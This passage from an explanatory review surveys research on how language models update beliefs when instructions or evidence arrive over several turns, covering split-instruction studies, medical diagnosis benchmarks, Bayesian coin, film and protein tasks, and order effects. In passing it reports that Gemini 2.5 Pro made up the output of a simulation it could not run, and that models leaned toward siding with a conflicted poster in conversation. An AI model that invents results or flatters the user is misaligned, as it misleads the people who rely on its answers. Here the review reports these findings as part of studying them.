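| Captions for tables | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Summaries with citations | 22 | 21 | 14 |

The score fell in 87 of the 88 pairs behind the first and last columns. The exception was Cohere's Command-A, whose score on table captions rose by 0.2 points.

Laban and colleagues report an average relative drop of 39%. For each model and task, they divided the conversation score by the single-prompt score, then averaged these ratios. GPT-4.1, for example, kept 75% of its single-prompt score on Python functions but only 49% on database queries. Its average over the six tasks was 62%, a drop of 38%.

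The paper's introduction gives a different figure, a 25-point fall from 90% to 65%, which would be a relative drop of only 28%. The 25-point fall is about right, but the 90% starting level is too high. With each task weighted equally, the average score falls by 26 points, from about 66 to 39. Only three tasks have single-prompt averages near 90, and their scores fall by 27 to 52 points.

### Lost ability or lost reliability

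Laban and colleagues had each model attempt each instruction ten times in each format, so they could separate the drop into changes in aptitude and unreliability. Aptitude is a model's 90th-percentile score on an instruction, and unreliability is the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. In conversation, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. A good run and a bad run on the same instruction were typically 50 points apart.

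On pass-or-fail tasks, a lower success rate shows up almost entirely as unreliability, unless the model fails nearly every time. If a model solves an instruction in all ten runs, its aptitude is 100 and its unreliability is 0. If it solves the instruction in only six runs, its aptitude is still 100, but its unreliability is also 100. The result does show that models became inconsistent on many tasks but could still solve them in some runs, so they had the skills they needed.

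Making the models less random didn't make them reliable in conversation. At temperature 0, where a model nearly always picks the most likely next word, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 when it got the whole instruction at once, but only from 41.0 to 29.7 in conversation, even with the simulated user also at temperature 0. A small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

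### What the controls show about the cause

Models scored far lower when they received the instructions over several turns than when they received them all at once. Splitting and rewording the instructions can't explain much of this drop, because models given the joined pieces averaged 95.1% of their score on the original instructions. That figure is slightly inflated, since the researchers had already removed instructions that split poorly. Length is also an unlikely cause, because most tasks needed fewer than 8,000 tokens.

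The drop also occurs with few turns. In a smaller experiment with 31 instructions, GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 points with everything in one message, 49 with two messages and 71 with eight.

Conversation alone isn't enough to lower accuracy, however. When Laban and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a German document to translate two sentences at a time, the translations scored about as well as when the models got the whole document at once. Each new pair of sentences adds to the translation without changing what came before, whereas a new requirement for a program may force the model to rewrite all of it.

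Two more controls repeated the user's earlier messages. In the first, each new message also restated all the previous pieces. In the second, the conversation ran normally, and then one extra message told the model that its earlier solutions were wrong, listed every piece and asked it to try again. These are the average scores on the four pass-or-fail tasks:

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
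| Whole instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Pieces joined in one prompt | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Pieces over several turns | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Earlier pieces repeated at every turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One recap at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The final recap closed roughly half of the gap between giving the instruction in pieces and giving it whole. That may overstate the value of restating the pieces, because the model also got another attempt and was told that its earlier ones had failed. With the recap, the model still scored 14 to 18 points below one that received the joined pieces in a new conversation. Both had all the requirements in the latest message, so the main difference was the earlier conversation, including the model's own failed answers.

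Other evidence also points to those answers. On Python functions and math, models scored 30.9 on average when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when they first did so in the last fifth. The models chose when to answer, so the problems they answered early may have differed from those they answered late. Later attempts also tended to be longer, possibly because the models were patching old answers instead of starting again. Even the correct Python programs from these conversations were 27% longer than correct programs written from the whole instruction.

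None of these controls splits the pieces over turns without letting the model reply in between, so they can't fully separate the effect of the layout from the effect of the model's own earlier answers.

### Newer models and the intent-mismatch explanation

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reran the four pass-or-fail tasks with two newer models and GPT-4o-mini. They revealed the pieces in a fixed, logical order, in case a confusing order had caused the failures. The last column shows results with their proposed fix, a "mediator" that rewrites the conversation.

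| | Whole instruction | Pieces over several turns | With the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

GPT-5.2's four single-prompt scores average 91.1, not 92.7, but this barely changes the size of the drop. GPT-5.2 lost nearly half its score, and DeepSeek's reasoning model lost 36%. The 15 models in the original study together lost 41% on these four tasks. So the drop still occurred in the two newer models, both released in late 2025, and a logical order didn't prevent it. Models have improved a lot since then, and these scores can't show how large the drop is for the strongest ones now. Studies of diagnosis with models from 2026 still find one likely cause of the drop, which is answering before receiving all the evidence.

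Liu and colleagues argue that the models get lost because they misread what the user wants. They write the probability of a response R, given the conversation C, as a sum over the user's possible intentions I:

$$P(R\mid C) = \sum_I P(R\mid I)\,P(I\mid C)$$

The first factor is how well the model carries out a clear request, and the second is how well it works out what the request is. On their account, splitting an instruction harms only the second. A model trained to be helpful guesses what a typical user would want. When the user then adds another piece of the instruction without objecting, the model treats this as approval of its guess. Larger models would have the same problem, they argue, because the missing information isn't in the conversation.

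That last argument works only for the early turns, since nobody can calculate Josh's profit before learning the price of the house. By the final turn, the user has supplied every piece, and models do well when they get the same pieces in one prompt.

There is more support for the idea that models mistake silence for approval. If they do, telling them their answers were wrong should help, and the final recap, which did this, raised scores by 16 to 18 points. But much of the gap remained, even though a clear correction and a full list of requirements should have removed nearly all the ambiguity.

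The mediator is a second model call that rewrites the conversation as one complete request, using rules drawn from a few earlier failures and successes. The assistant then answers that request. This recovered more than half of the loss for all three models. The improvement could have come from clarifying the user's intentions or from hiding the assistant's old answers, since the mediator did both and one of its example rules was to ignore what the assistant said. In the original study, GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4 on the same four tasks when it received the joined pieces in a new prompt, compared with 73.9 with the mediator. The wording of the pieces differed slightly, but there is little sign that interpreting them was the main difficulty.

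Forgetting seems to be a weaker explanation than either. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a memory system that stored and retrieved facts from the conversation, and its score rose only from 53.6 to 56.5. A summary of the conversation brought the score to 54.7.

### Why split instructions are not quite split evidence

Each piece of an instruction can change which answer is right, while a piece of evidence helps to find an answer that was already fixed. In the bag problem, the bag is mostly red or mostly blue before anyone draws a ball, and there is a correct belief after every draw. There is no correct belief about Josh's profit after the first message, because facts are missing. The best reply is to ask for them, and a model that gives a number has to invent them.

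The effect of a missing piece also depends on the task. A program that ignores one requirement usually fails outright, whereas a doctor who overlooks one weak test result may estimate a probability that is off by a few percentage points and still reach the right diagnosis. For both reasons, the 39% drop is a poor guide to how much accuracy a model would lose when evidence is split up.

The possible mechanisms carry over better, since in both settings a model can commit to an answer too soon and then build on it. The translation result suggests that the drop in accuracy depends on how much of the earlier answer each new piece can overturn. Evidence about a hypothesis is an intermediate case, because each new result needs only one multiplication in Bayes' rule but can still reverse the conclusion.

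### Diagnosis from partial records

Medical diagnosis is closer to the situation Bayes' rule describes, because the patient's illness doesn't depend on what the doctor says next. But a model can score lower with sequential evidence for three reasons, and only the first is a failure of belief updating. It may have all the evidence and combine it badly, it may answer before the decisive evidence arrives, or, if it has to ask for the evidence, it may never obtain it.

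*Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on Safe-Psych, a benchmark of 1,048 notes from a psychiatric hospital in Romania. Each note has three to five sections, starting with the patient's symptoms, followed by information such as psychiatric history and examination results. Psychiatrists marked the earliest section at which a diagnosis was justified, or judged that the whole note was insufficient. The models saw either the whole note at once or one section at a time, stopping once they made a diagnosis. Each sequential prompt repeated the earlier sections, so forgetting is unlikely to explain errors.

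The models were clearly less accurate when they received the note one section at a time than when they received it whole. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate with the whole note, but its accuracy fell the most in the sequential version, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had smaller drops. When the prompt didn't mention asking for information or declining to answer, the models made the vast majority of their diagnoses before the point the psychiatrists had marked. GPT-5.4 asked for more information after the first section in only about a quarter of the cases that called for it.

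The early diagnoses were less accurate than those made on time. That could partly reflect differences between cases, since the models may have answered early more often on some kinds of case than others. A diagnosis also ended the case, so a model that answered early never saw the remaining sections. Much of the accuracy gap in Safe-Psych may therefore come from comparing answers based on a whole note with answers based on part of one. The benchmark never requires a model to read every section in turn before answering, so it can't measure how well the model combines them.

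When told to wait for sufficient evidence, the models made fewer early diagnoses but left many cases undiagnosed, and accuracy recovered only a little.

### Making the model wait

*Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested early answering more directly. The researchers turned 1,050 published case reports into sequences of about 26 observations each, with ten candidate diagnoses. After each observation, the model could wait or give a final diagnosis. Three other models marked the first point at which the evidence ruled out all the wrong candidates, and the researchers kept only the cases on which all three agreed. People checked a sample of these marks.

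All nine models often answered at the wrong time. Qwen3-8B answered too early in 99.1% of cases and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 24.6%. Letting models reason at length raised the rate of early answers to between 94.1% and 99.7% in the seven models tested that way. Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy on the cases it answered also fell, from 72.9% to 36.8%, even though extra reasoning usually helps models on difficult questions.

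Feng and colleagues then took the cases that each model had answered too early and replaced every early diagnosis with "wait" until the evidence was sufficient. After that point, the model could decide freely again. Depending on the model, between 32.9% and 50.5% of these cases changed from failure to success. After subtracting the cases that changed from success to failure, accuracy rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points.

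This is much stronger evidence than the comparison of early and on-time diagnoses in Safe-Psych, because the same model faced the same case with the observations in the same order. The models could often combine the evidence well enough when they had to read it. But in the experiment, someone had to know in advance when the evidence would be sufficient, and a doctor using the model wouldn't know that.

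*Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) similarly reports that models often corrected wrong diagnoses as more evidence arrived, especially if they had held back from answering. In the split-instruction results, by contrast, models seldom recovered from a bad start, possibly because a long program built on wrong assumptions is harder to replace than a wrong diagnosis.

Models can also lose accuracy by waiting too long to answer. In a later comparison by Feng and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 answered early in only 11.3% of cases but never answered in 59.8%. Unanswered cases counted as errors, so its accuracy was 34.2%, the lowest of five models. A control system that supplied medical reference material and checked each proposed diagnosis raised its accuracy to 85.3%.

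The reference material and the checks account for only part of that improvement. Without either, Opus still reached 75.0% on a sample of 200 cases. In that version, the system gave the model the complete evidence at every step and showed it at most its last two actions. The other four models scored about the same as they had without the system, or slightly worse. Opus may have kept waiting partly because it could see a long run of its own decisions to wait.

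### When the model has to find the evidence

In a viva voce, or oral examination, a medical student questions a simulated patient and orders tests before naming the disease. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) tested six models this way on roughly a thousand cases. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named the right disease first in 69% of cases when it received the full record and in 35% when it had to gather the information itself. The other five models' accuracy fell from 47–63% to 16–32%.

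All three causes contribute to this gap, but missing evidence probably accounts for much of it. Gemini typically took fewer than nine actions per run, and the models generally missed many of the relevant findings. If Gemini had obtained most of the right evidence and weighed it slightly wrong, its top five suggestions should usually have included the correct disease. They did in only 48% of the interactive cases, compared with 86% when the model had the full record.

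Chiu and colleagues attribute more of the failures to reasoning. They used a language model to sort the failures and got 348 cases of poor initial hypotheses, 291 of stopping too soon, 90 of inadequate testing and 9 of coding errors. These categories overlap, because a model that fixes on the wrong disease orders the wrong tests, and one that stops too soon misses the remaining results. Giving each model the findings it had collected in a fresh prompt would have shown how often they were enough for a correct diagnosis. Chiu and colleagues also ran each of the six models only once, and all of them date from 2025 or earlier.

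*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes by checking whether the information a model had gathered was enough to determine the answer, regardless of what the model answered. On the paper's logic problems, the models answered correctly when they received the missing facts, so their failures came from not obtaining those facts. The models usually recognized that something was missing but underestimated how much. When a problem lacked two facts, they underestimated the number missing about four times as often as they overestimated it.

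Results differed in the game of Twenty Questions. Huang and colleagues gave several models the same complete dialogues and asked them to name the hidden object. Stronger models did so more reliably. Since every model had the same text, the difference came from how well they combined the evidence, rather than from asking better questions or waiting longer.

The models in this test read the whole dialogue at once, which is a form of batch presentation. Models can therefore combine evidence poorly even when they receive it all at once, and a model that combines findings badly over several turns might do just as badly with all of them in one prompt.

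Spreading questions over several turns can help even when the model chooses what to ask. On Huang and colleagues' logic and gene-regulation problems, models with the same total number of questions often gathered more of the information they needed this way, since each answer could guide the next question. On a set of easier math problems, however, a limit of one question per turn often led them to stop early and guess.

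## Comparing stated beliefs with Bayes' rule

Comparing a model's probabilities with the reference posterior shows whether the model changes its beliefs too much or too little when evidence arrives, and by how much, which can't be learned from scoring a diagnosis as right or wrong. The most detailed comparison is *BayesBench*, in which Samanta and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on four tasks. The models were Llama 3 with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion. Both families date from 2024 and are well behind current models. The researchers also read each belief from the probabilities of single answer letters, so the models could not reason before answering.

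### A hundred coin tosses

In the simplest task, a model sees 100 tosses of a coin whose chance of heads, unknown to the model, is 25%, 50% or 75%. It predicts the next toss as the record grows. The reference prediction is (k + 1)/(n + 2), the formula from the earlier coin example, which gives a 25.5% chance of heads after 25 heads in 100 tosses.

The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction. Predictions for the three coins grew further apart as the tosses accumulated, most clearly in the larger models. But small models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones frequently gave probabilities near 0% or 100% when the reference was much more moderate, which Samanta and colleagues call over-updating.

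Part of the overshoot may come from the prompt, which told the models to predict the next flip and respond with only A or B. If a coin lands tails three times in four, the best single guess is tails every time. A model that has the bias exactly right and always gives its best guess would put nearly all its probability on the letter for tails, as if it believed tails was almost certain. We can't tell from the letter probabilities whether a model is doing this or has badly misjudged the coin. Asking for the chance of tails as a percentage would have helped separate the two cases.

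Samanta and colleagues also use the coin task to compare the two presentations directly. One version gives the model a new prompt containing all the evidence so far, and the other splits the evidence across turns without answers. Small models gave noticeably different answers in the two versions. The difference was smaller in larger models, but they still had calibration problems.

The gap was largest for the smallest Qwen model, so the researchers varied the number of tosses per message for that model. These are its average errors, in percentage points:

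| Tosses per message | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 26.4 | 18.2 | 15.8 | 15.3 | 17.7 | 21.5 | 18.2 |

Forgetting is an unlikely cause, because the last message always gave the running totals. The model never saw its earlier answers, so they can't be the cause either. That leaves the layout, a long run of very short messages. Samanta and colleagues also attribute the effect to how the tosses were arranged in messages, and report no such effect when each message carries a complete piece of information.

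The errors don't change smoothly with the number of tosses, so a difference of two or three points probably means little. Even in its best format, the model was 15 points from the reference on average, so most of its error was present whichever way it received the tosses.

### Recognizing the viewer but missing the rating

In the film task, a new user rates 50 films one at a time. The model has to work out which of four types of viewer the user is, then predict the user's rating of one more film. Samanta and colleagues built the types from real ratings on the site MovieLens. They first subtracted each person's average rating, so that the types would differ in taste rather than in how generously they rate. The largest group, 42% of users, likes arthouse films and classics, and the smallest, 12%, likes dark crime films and thrillers. Exact Bayesian inference identifies the right type 82% of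 the time after 20 ratings.

The table shows the average total variation distance between each model's beliefs and the reference, where lower is better.

| Model | Distance on viewer type | Distance on film rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.614 | 0.281 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.613 | 0.367 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.558 | 0.498 |
| Llama 8B | 0.619 | 0.397 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.514 | 0.565 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.473 | 0.657 |
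| Llama 70B | 0.454 | 0.530 |

The four models that inferred the viewer type most closely to the reference also predicted ratings that were furthest from it. Samanta and colleagues conclude that larger models infer more about the viewer but don't reliably use what they infer. To test this, they told each model which type it had found most likely and asked it to predict the rating again. Predictions improved for several models, but the gains were modest and uneven.

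The hint may have helped so little because the models, unlike the reference, didn't have each type's ratings of the film in question. The prompt gave each type's average rating for the 50 films but left that film out so that the models couldn't simply look up the answer. Even a model that identified the viewer's type perfectly would have had to guess the rating from the film's genres, which the researchers had replaced with labels such as "Feature D".

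Growing confidence could also produce the reversal. A viewer's rating stays uncertain even when the viewer's type is known. Suppose the reference gives one to five stars probabilities of 5%, 10%, 25%, 40% and 20%. A model that gives every rating 20% is at a distance of 0.25 from the reference. A model that puts all its probability on four stars, the most likely rating, is at a distance of 0.60, even though its average of 4 is closer to the reference average of 3.6 than the first model's average of 3.

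For the viewer's type, by contrast, the reference becomes more certain as ratings accumulate, so a confident model that picks the right type gets closer to the reference. Larger models could therefore do better on the type and worse on the rating just by becoming more confident about both. This would fit their behavior in the coin task, and also the finding that the error in the models' average predicted rating in the film task generally fell or leveled off as evidence came in.

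### Receiving the facts or discussing them

The other two tasks have no exact posterior, but they show what happens when a model discusses the evidence as it arrives. For the social-judgment task, Samanta and colleagues took 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. A separate model split each post into five to ten facts. In the passive version, the tested model received the facts in order, with "Noted." between them. In the active version, a second copy of the tested model played the poster and gave the facts one at a time in a neutral, apologetic or defensive style, while the tested model replied as an adviser.

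In the active version, the models gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault. This bias was strongest early, when the facts were mostly background. Larger models reduced it as more relevant facts arrived, but smaller ones tended to keep it. The poster's style made no clear difference to the final verdict, though it affected the replies. For instance, apologetic posters got more reassurance.

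Siding with the poster raises errors when the poster is at fault and lowers them otherwise. With the two groups weighted equally, overall error rose clearly only for Qwen 14B and 32B. Readers judged only 14 of the 100 posters to be at fault, so the results for that group come from few stories.

In one of them, a brewery worker takes home damaged cans against the boss's explicit orders and then admits feeling bad about it. Llama 8B's probability that the worker was in the wrong started at 44% and ended at 6%. Llama 70B's went from 100% to 0%, then back to 100% as the admissions accumulated. Its final probability matched the readers' verdict, but its updates violated Bayes' rule, under which a probability of exactly 0% can never rise.

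For the triage task, the researchers used 100 medical cases, balanced across four levels of urgency, and split each into five to eight symptom reports. A simulated patient used one of four reporting styles: describing the symptoms accurately, exaggerating them, playing them down or insisting on a self-diagnosis found online. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models assigned a probability of about 80% to the correct style. Their estimates of urgency improved little, although it helped several models to be told which style they had inferred.

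Samanta and colleagues isolated the effect of conversation by comparing the two versions using only accurate patients. In the active version, the final probability of the correct urgency level was lower by 0.054 for Llama 3B, 0.075 for Qwen 7B, 0.134 for Qwen 14B, 0.171 for Qwen 3B and 0.173 for Llama 8B. The two largest models had gaps of 0.022 (Qwen 32B) and −0.012 (Llama 70B), both within the margin of error. The loss disappeared in the largest models, as the coin gap nearly did, but it didn't shrink steadily with size, since Llama 8B lost about three times as much as Llama 3B.

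Unlike the passive version, the active version had a simulator reword the facts and kept the model's own replies in its context. In the social-judgment task, the instructions also differed: the passive model had to judge the poster, while the active one had to hold a conversation. Any of these differences could have caused the gaps, so we can't tell from the gaps how much a model's own words affect its later beliefs.

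Even when patients reported their symptoms accurately, the models labeled between 54% and 95% of "urgent" cases as emergencies. Samanta and colleagues see this as another example of larger models overshooting. It may also reflect caution, since a needless trip to the emergency room usually does less harm than a missed heart attack. The models responded sensibly to individual symptoms. Alarming symptoms raised the estimated urgency more than neutral or reassuring ones, and important symptoms moved it more than minor ones. The errors came from combining the symptoms and turning them into one of four labels.

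### How much reasoning helps

Filbry and colleagues tested newer models, some of them both with and without written reasoning. Their ProteinWorld task gives a model eight invented proteins, the results of up to six experiments, and every probability needed for an exact answer. Each question is a fresh cumulative prompt that includes the original prior and all the results so far, but not the model's earlier beliefs.

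Their other task was Twenty Questions about a hidden animal. Nobody can write down a true posterior over all animals, so the researchers built one from the model's own judgments. They asked the model how likely a "yes" was for one animal and one question at a time, and multiplied the results. They then compared this posterior with the model's judgment of how well each animal fitted all the answers at once. This comes close to comparing batch and sequential evidence, except that the researchers did the sequential arithmetic themselves.

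Without reasoning, none of the five models followed Bayes' rule well. In both tasks, their beliefs were far from the reference after only a few results. By the end, they gave the true protein or animal a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments did.

In a smaller example with four proteins, one measurement nearly ruled out two of them and favored one of the other two by about 29 to 1, so the correct probability for the favored protein was 96.7%. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B picked the right protein but gave it only 64.3%, as if the evidence had favored it by less than 2 to 1. With reasoning, it wrote out each likelihood, applied Bayes' rule and got 96.7%.

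This improvement was typical. With reasoning, the three models that Filbry and colleagues tested both ways came very close to the exact posterior in the standard version of ProteinWorld, regardless of how many results they had. Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian agent throughout. In Twenty Questions, its beliefs stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The remaining ProteinWorld errors came mostly from arithmetic mistakes or from answers cut off by the token limit. The models also spent thousands of tokens rechecking correct answers, which would use a lot of compute in a system that updates at every step.

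Reasoning alone was not enough in a harder version, where the likelihoods have no exact formula. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's beliefs after two experiments in an example with four proteins.

| Protein | Reference | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
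| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

Gemini correctly recognized that it needed a simulation but had no way to run one, so it described the procedure and made up the output. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it approximated by hand and gave 0% to two proteins whose combined probability should have been 42%. Wrongly assigning 0% is especially harmful under belief-only updating, because multiplying zero by any later likelihood still gives zero. With access to Python, Gemini wrote a correct simulation and came within 1.4 percentage points of the reference for every protein.

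Some systems avoid asking a model for a whole posterior. BED-LLM, for example, asks the model only how likely each answer to a question is under one hypothesis, and combines these probabilities outside the model. Filbry and colleagues rebuilt BED-LLM for Twenty Questions and compared it with a single prompt that asked a reasoning model to do the whole task. Across three recent open models, the single prompt did about as well, and sometimes better.

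None of this tests stepwise updating, because the models had the whole record in view whenever they stated a belief and could restart the calculation from the original prior. The separate betting test shows how much a model's answers can vary when it can't see its previous ones. In separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a Democrat a 50% chance of winning the 2028 US presidential election and gave someone other than a Democrat 55%. It also gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of the Donbas by a certain date, but an 80% chance of controlling at least 75% by then. The test counts both pairs as contradictions, although the second is off by 20 percentage points and the first by only 5.

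### When breaking Bayes' rule gives better results

A model can also do worse on a task when it follows Bayes' rule more closely. Chen and colleagues compared several ways for a model to take in evidence, using the information processing gap to score each against a Bayesian reference. According to Filbry and colleagues, that reference came from the model's own priors and likelihoods for four fixed hypotheses. Some methods gave nearly Bayesian updates. Others seemed to rely on a heuristic learned in training, and these often did better on the task than the first group.

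The gap is zero only when the model updates exactly, but the score doesn't measure whether the model's prior and likelihoods are correct. If they are wrong, exact updating passes the full error on to the answer.

The two bags from earlier show how a heuristic can be more accurate than exact updating when a model's likelihoods are wrong. The bags hold 70% and 30% red balls, but suppose a model estimates 90% and 10%. Its likelihood ratio for a red ball is then 9 instead of 7/3. After red, red, blue, exact updating gives odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.90, when the correct answer is 0.70. If the model instead takes the square root of each likelihood ratio, like the "half-strength" reasoner, its odds are 3 to 1, or 0.75.

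| | Final belief | Information processing gap | Long-run Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact updating, wrong bags | 0.90 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Half-strength updating, wrong bags | 0.75 | 0.092 | 0.213 |
| Exact updating, right bags | 0.70 | 0 | 0.210 |

The exact updater has a perfect information processing gap, but its Brier score is no better than if it had ignored the draws and said 50%. The half-strength updater overstates the evidence and then underweights it, and the two errors nearly cancel. The initial mistake needn't be large, since half-strength updating already scores better on these draws if the model thinks the bags hold 77% and 23% red. If the model has the right percentages, half-strength updating scores worse, because it gives a probability of 0.60 instead of 0.70.

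Models sometimes overstate likelihoods. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) gave two models a 2019 experiment on judging whether someone is a doctor or a nurse. Both models' final beliefs were close to what their own priors and likelihoods implied, but the likelihoods were so extreme that they resembled fixed rules. GPT-4o's final beliefs tended to be lower than its own numbers implied. This is inconsistent, but it could make the beliefs more accurate if the likelihoods were too extreme.

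Engineers can build the same correction into a system on purpose. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecasting system in which a language model estimates the likelihoods and ordinary code applies Bayes' rule. Each likelihood can be raised to a power α below 1, which in log-odds gives

$$\text{new log-odds} = \text{old log-odds} + \alpha \log LR$$

An α of 0.5 halves the strength of each update, and 0.39 would exactly correct the mistake about the bags. The same adjustment helps when several news reports repeat one another, since treating them as independent also overstates the evidence. The researchers compare this method with the model's own written updates on the same sequence of evidence. However, they chose α on the same sample they used for the comparison, which favors the corrected version.

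### Why studies disagree about over- and underreaction

Researchers have reported that models follow Bayes' rule but start from a bad prior, that they forget old evidence, that they overreact to new evidence, and that larger models are more coherent. Differences in the models, the tasks and how the models were asked for their beliefs explain more of this disagreement than whether the models received the evidence all at once or one piece at a time.

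*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that models broadly follow Bayesian updates on biased coins and that most of the error comes from the prior. The prior could also explain the results of the small models in BayesBench. If a model starts out as sure that a coin is fair as someone who has seen 50 heads in 100 tosses, then 25 heads in the next 100 tosses lower its predicted chance of heads only to 37.5%, while the reference gives 25.5%. The prior can't easily explain the results of the larger models, because with any Beta prior that treats heads and tails alike, the prediction lies between 50% and the observed share of heads and so never overshoots that share.

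Imran and colleagues' finding that coherence rises with scale also seems to conflict with the overshooting of larger models. Part of the conflict comes from measuring coherence with a correlation, which doesn't penalize consistent overshooting. But that doesn't explain why Imran and colleagues' models reacted too weakly, with slopes all below 1. The most likely explanation is that those models had only learned to predict text, while Samanta and colleagues used models trained further to follow instructions. Samanta and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which found that the model was well calibrated before this further training and much less so after it. A direct test would run both versions of one model on the same coin.

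Forgetting, or giving older evidence too little weight, is a separate error. According to Samanta and colleagues' summary, Zhang and colleagues (2025) model language models as Bayesian filters that systematically discount evidence. A Bayesian filter is a method for tracking a quantity as data arrive, and the tests used dice and curves whose true parameters shifted over time. Discounting old data is sensible when the parameters can change, because tosses made before a coin was swapped give no information about the new coin. If the coin stays the same, discounting throws away useful evidence. The earlier finding that models gave 64 listed tosses the weight of only 20 to 53 new ones suggests that they discount evidence even when the coin is fixed.

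However, discounting can't account for the overshoot in the coin task. Suppose a model gives each toss 95% of the weight of the one after it, so that its predictions rest on the equivalent of about 20 tosses. If the coin lands heads 25% of the time, the model's predicted probability of heads would vary with recent tosses but still average between 25% and 27%.

That finding is easier to reconcile with *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), in which models chose batches of experiments and received the results in rounds. Their beliefs moved too much in the first round, apparently overwriting most of the prior, and later changes were better calibrated. A model that gives old information too little weight will seem forgetful if that information is a list of tosses and seem to overreact if it is a prior.

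*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied the coherence coefficient to games with hidden information and found that agreement with Bayes' rule declined as play went on. A test with only three pieces of evidence could miss this decline. The reasoning models that stayed consistent over ten questions had an easier task than a player in a long game, because each answer narrowed down a fixed set of facts and no opponent was choosing what to reveal.

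## Testing whether the order of the evidence changes the belief

If a model discounts old evidence, the order of the evidence should also affect its belief. Researchers can test this without knowing the correct belief. The model may give too much weight to the latest evidence (a recency effect), as Agranov and Reshidi's participants did, or to the earliest (a primacy effect).

### The belief-adjustment model

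Psychologists were studying order effects in people long before language models existed. Their best-known account is the belief-adjustment model, which Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992. In this model, a person treats the current belief as an anchor and adjusts it for each new item:

$$S_k = S_{k-1} + w_k\,[\,s(x_k) - R\,]$$

Here S_k is the belief after item k, on a scale from 0 to 1. The person's rating of item k is s(x_k), R is the reference point for that rating, and w_k is the weight of the adjustment. When people judge whether evidence supports or opposes a hypothesis, R is 0 and the rating runs from −1 to 1. The weight is then αS_{k−1} for opposing evidence and β(1 − S_{k−1}) for supporting evidence, where α and β are the person's sensitivity to opposing and supporting evidence.

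Opposing evidence therefore lowers a strong belief more than a weak one. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) describe this as a contrast or surprise effect in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*. In the bag problem, suppose α and β are both 1 and the person rates a red ball at 0.4 and a blue ball at −0.4. A red ball raises the belief in the mostly red bag from 0.50 to 0.70, as Bayes' rule requires. A blue ball should then return it to 0.50, but the person subtracts 0.4 × 0.70 and ends at 0.42. If the blue ball comes first, the belief falls to 0.30 and then rises to 0.58. In both orders, the final belief leans toward the color drawn last.

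The size of this effect follows from the equation. Let a be the strength of a supporting item and b the strength of an opposing one, each already multiplied by the person's sensitivity. Then

$$S_{\text{supporting last}} - S_{\text{opposing last}} = ab$$

In the example, this is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the starting belief makes no difference. The order of two supporting items doesn't matter, because each one shrinks the remaining distance to 1 by a fixed proportion. The model therefore predicts recency for mixed evidence and no order effect when all the evidence points one way. Experiments in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found recency with mixed evidence, and a stronger effect when the items differed more in strength. Training the participants didn't remove it.

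Hogarth and Einhorn also predicted that the order effect depends on when people make their judgment. If the task is short and simple, people who judge after every item should show recency, and people who judge only at the end should show primacy. If the task is complex, both groups should show recency, because combining many items at once is hard and people fall back on adjusting their belief item by item.

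### Guilt and innocence in different orders

Legal cases suit this test because a court hears one side before the other. In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, Qiao and Lagnado gave 159 people a murder case with four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defense evidence. Some estimated the probability of guilt after each piece, and others only after each set of four.

Those who judged piece by piece showed a clear recency effect. Their final estimates of the probability of guilt averaged 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defense did. The other group showed no reliable difference, contrary to Hogarth and Einhorn's prediction for complex tasks. In a second experiment, 93 people judged the first set piece by piece and the second set as a whole. Their estimates averaged 60.7% with the prosecution last and 55.4% with the defense last, which was also not a reliable difference.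 Qiao and Lagnado conclude that recency comes from judging the latest evidence piece by piece. But the second experiment was small, and its results are compatible with a true gap of up to about 15 points.

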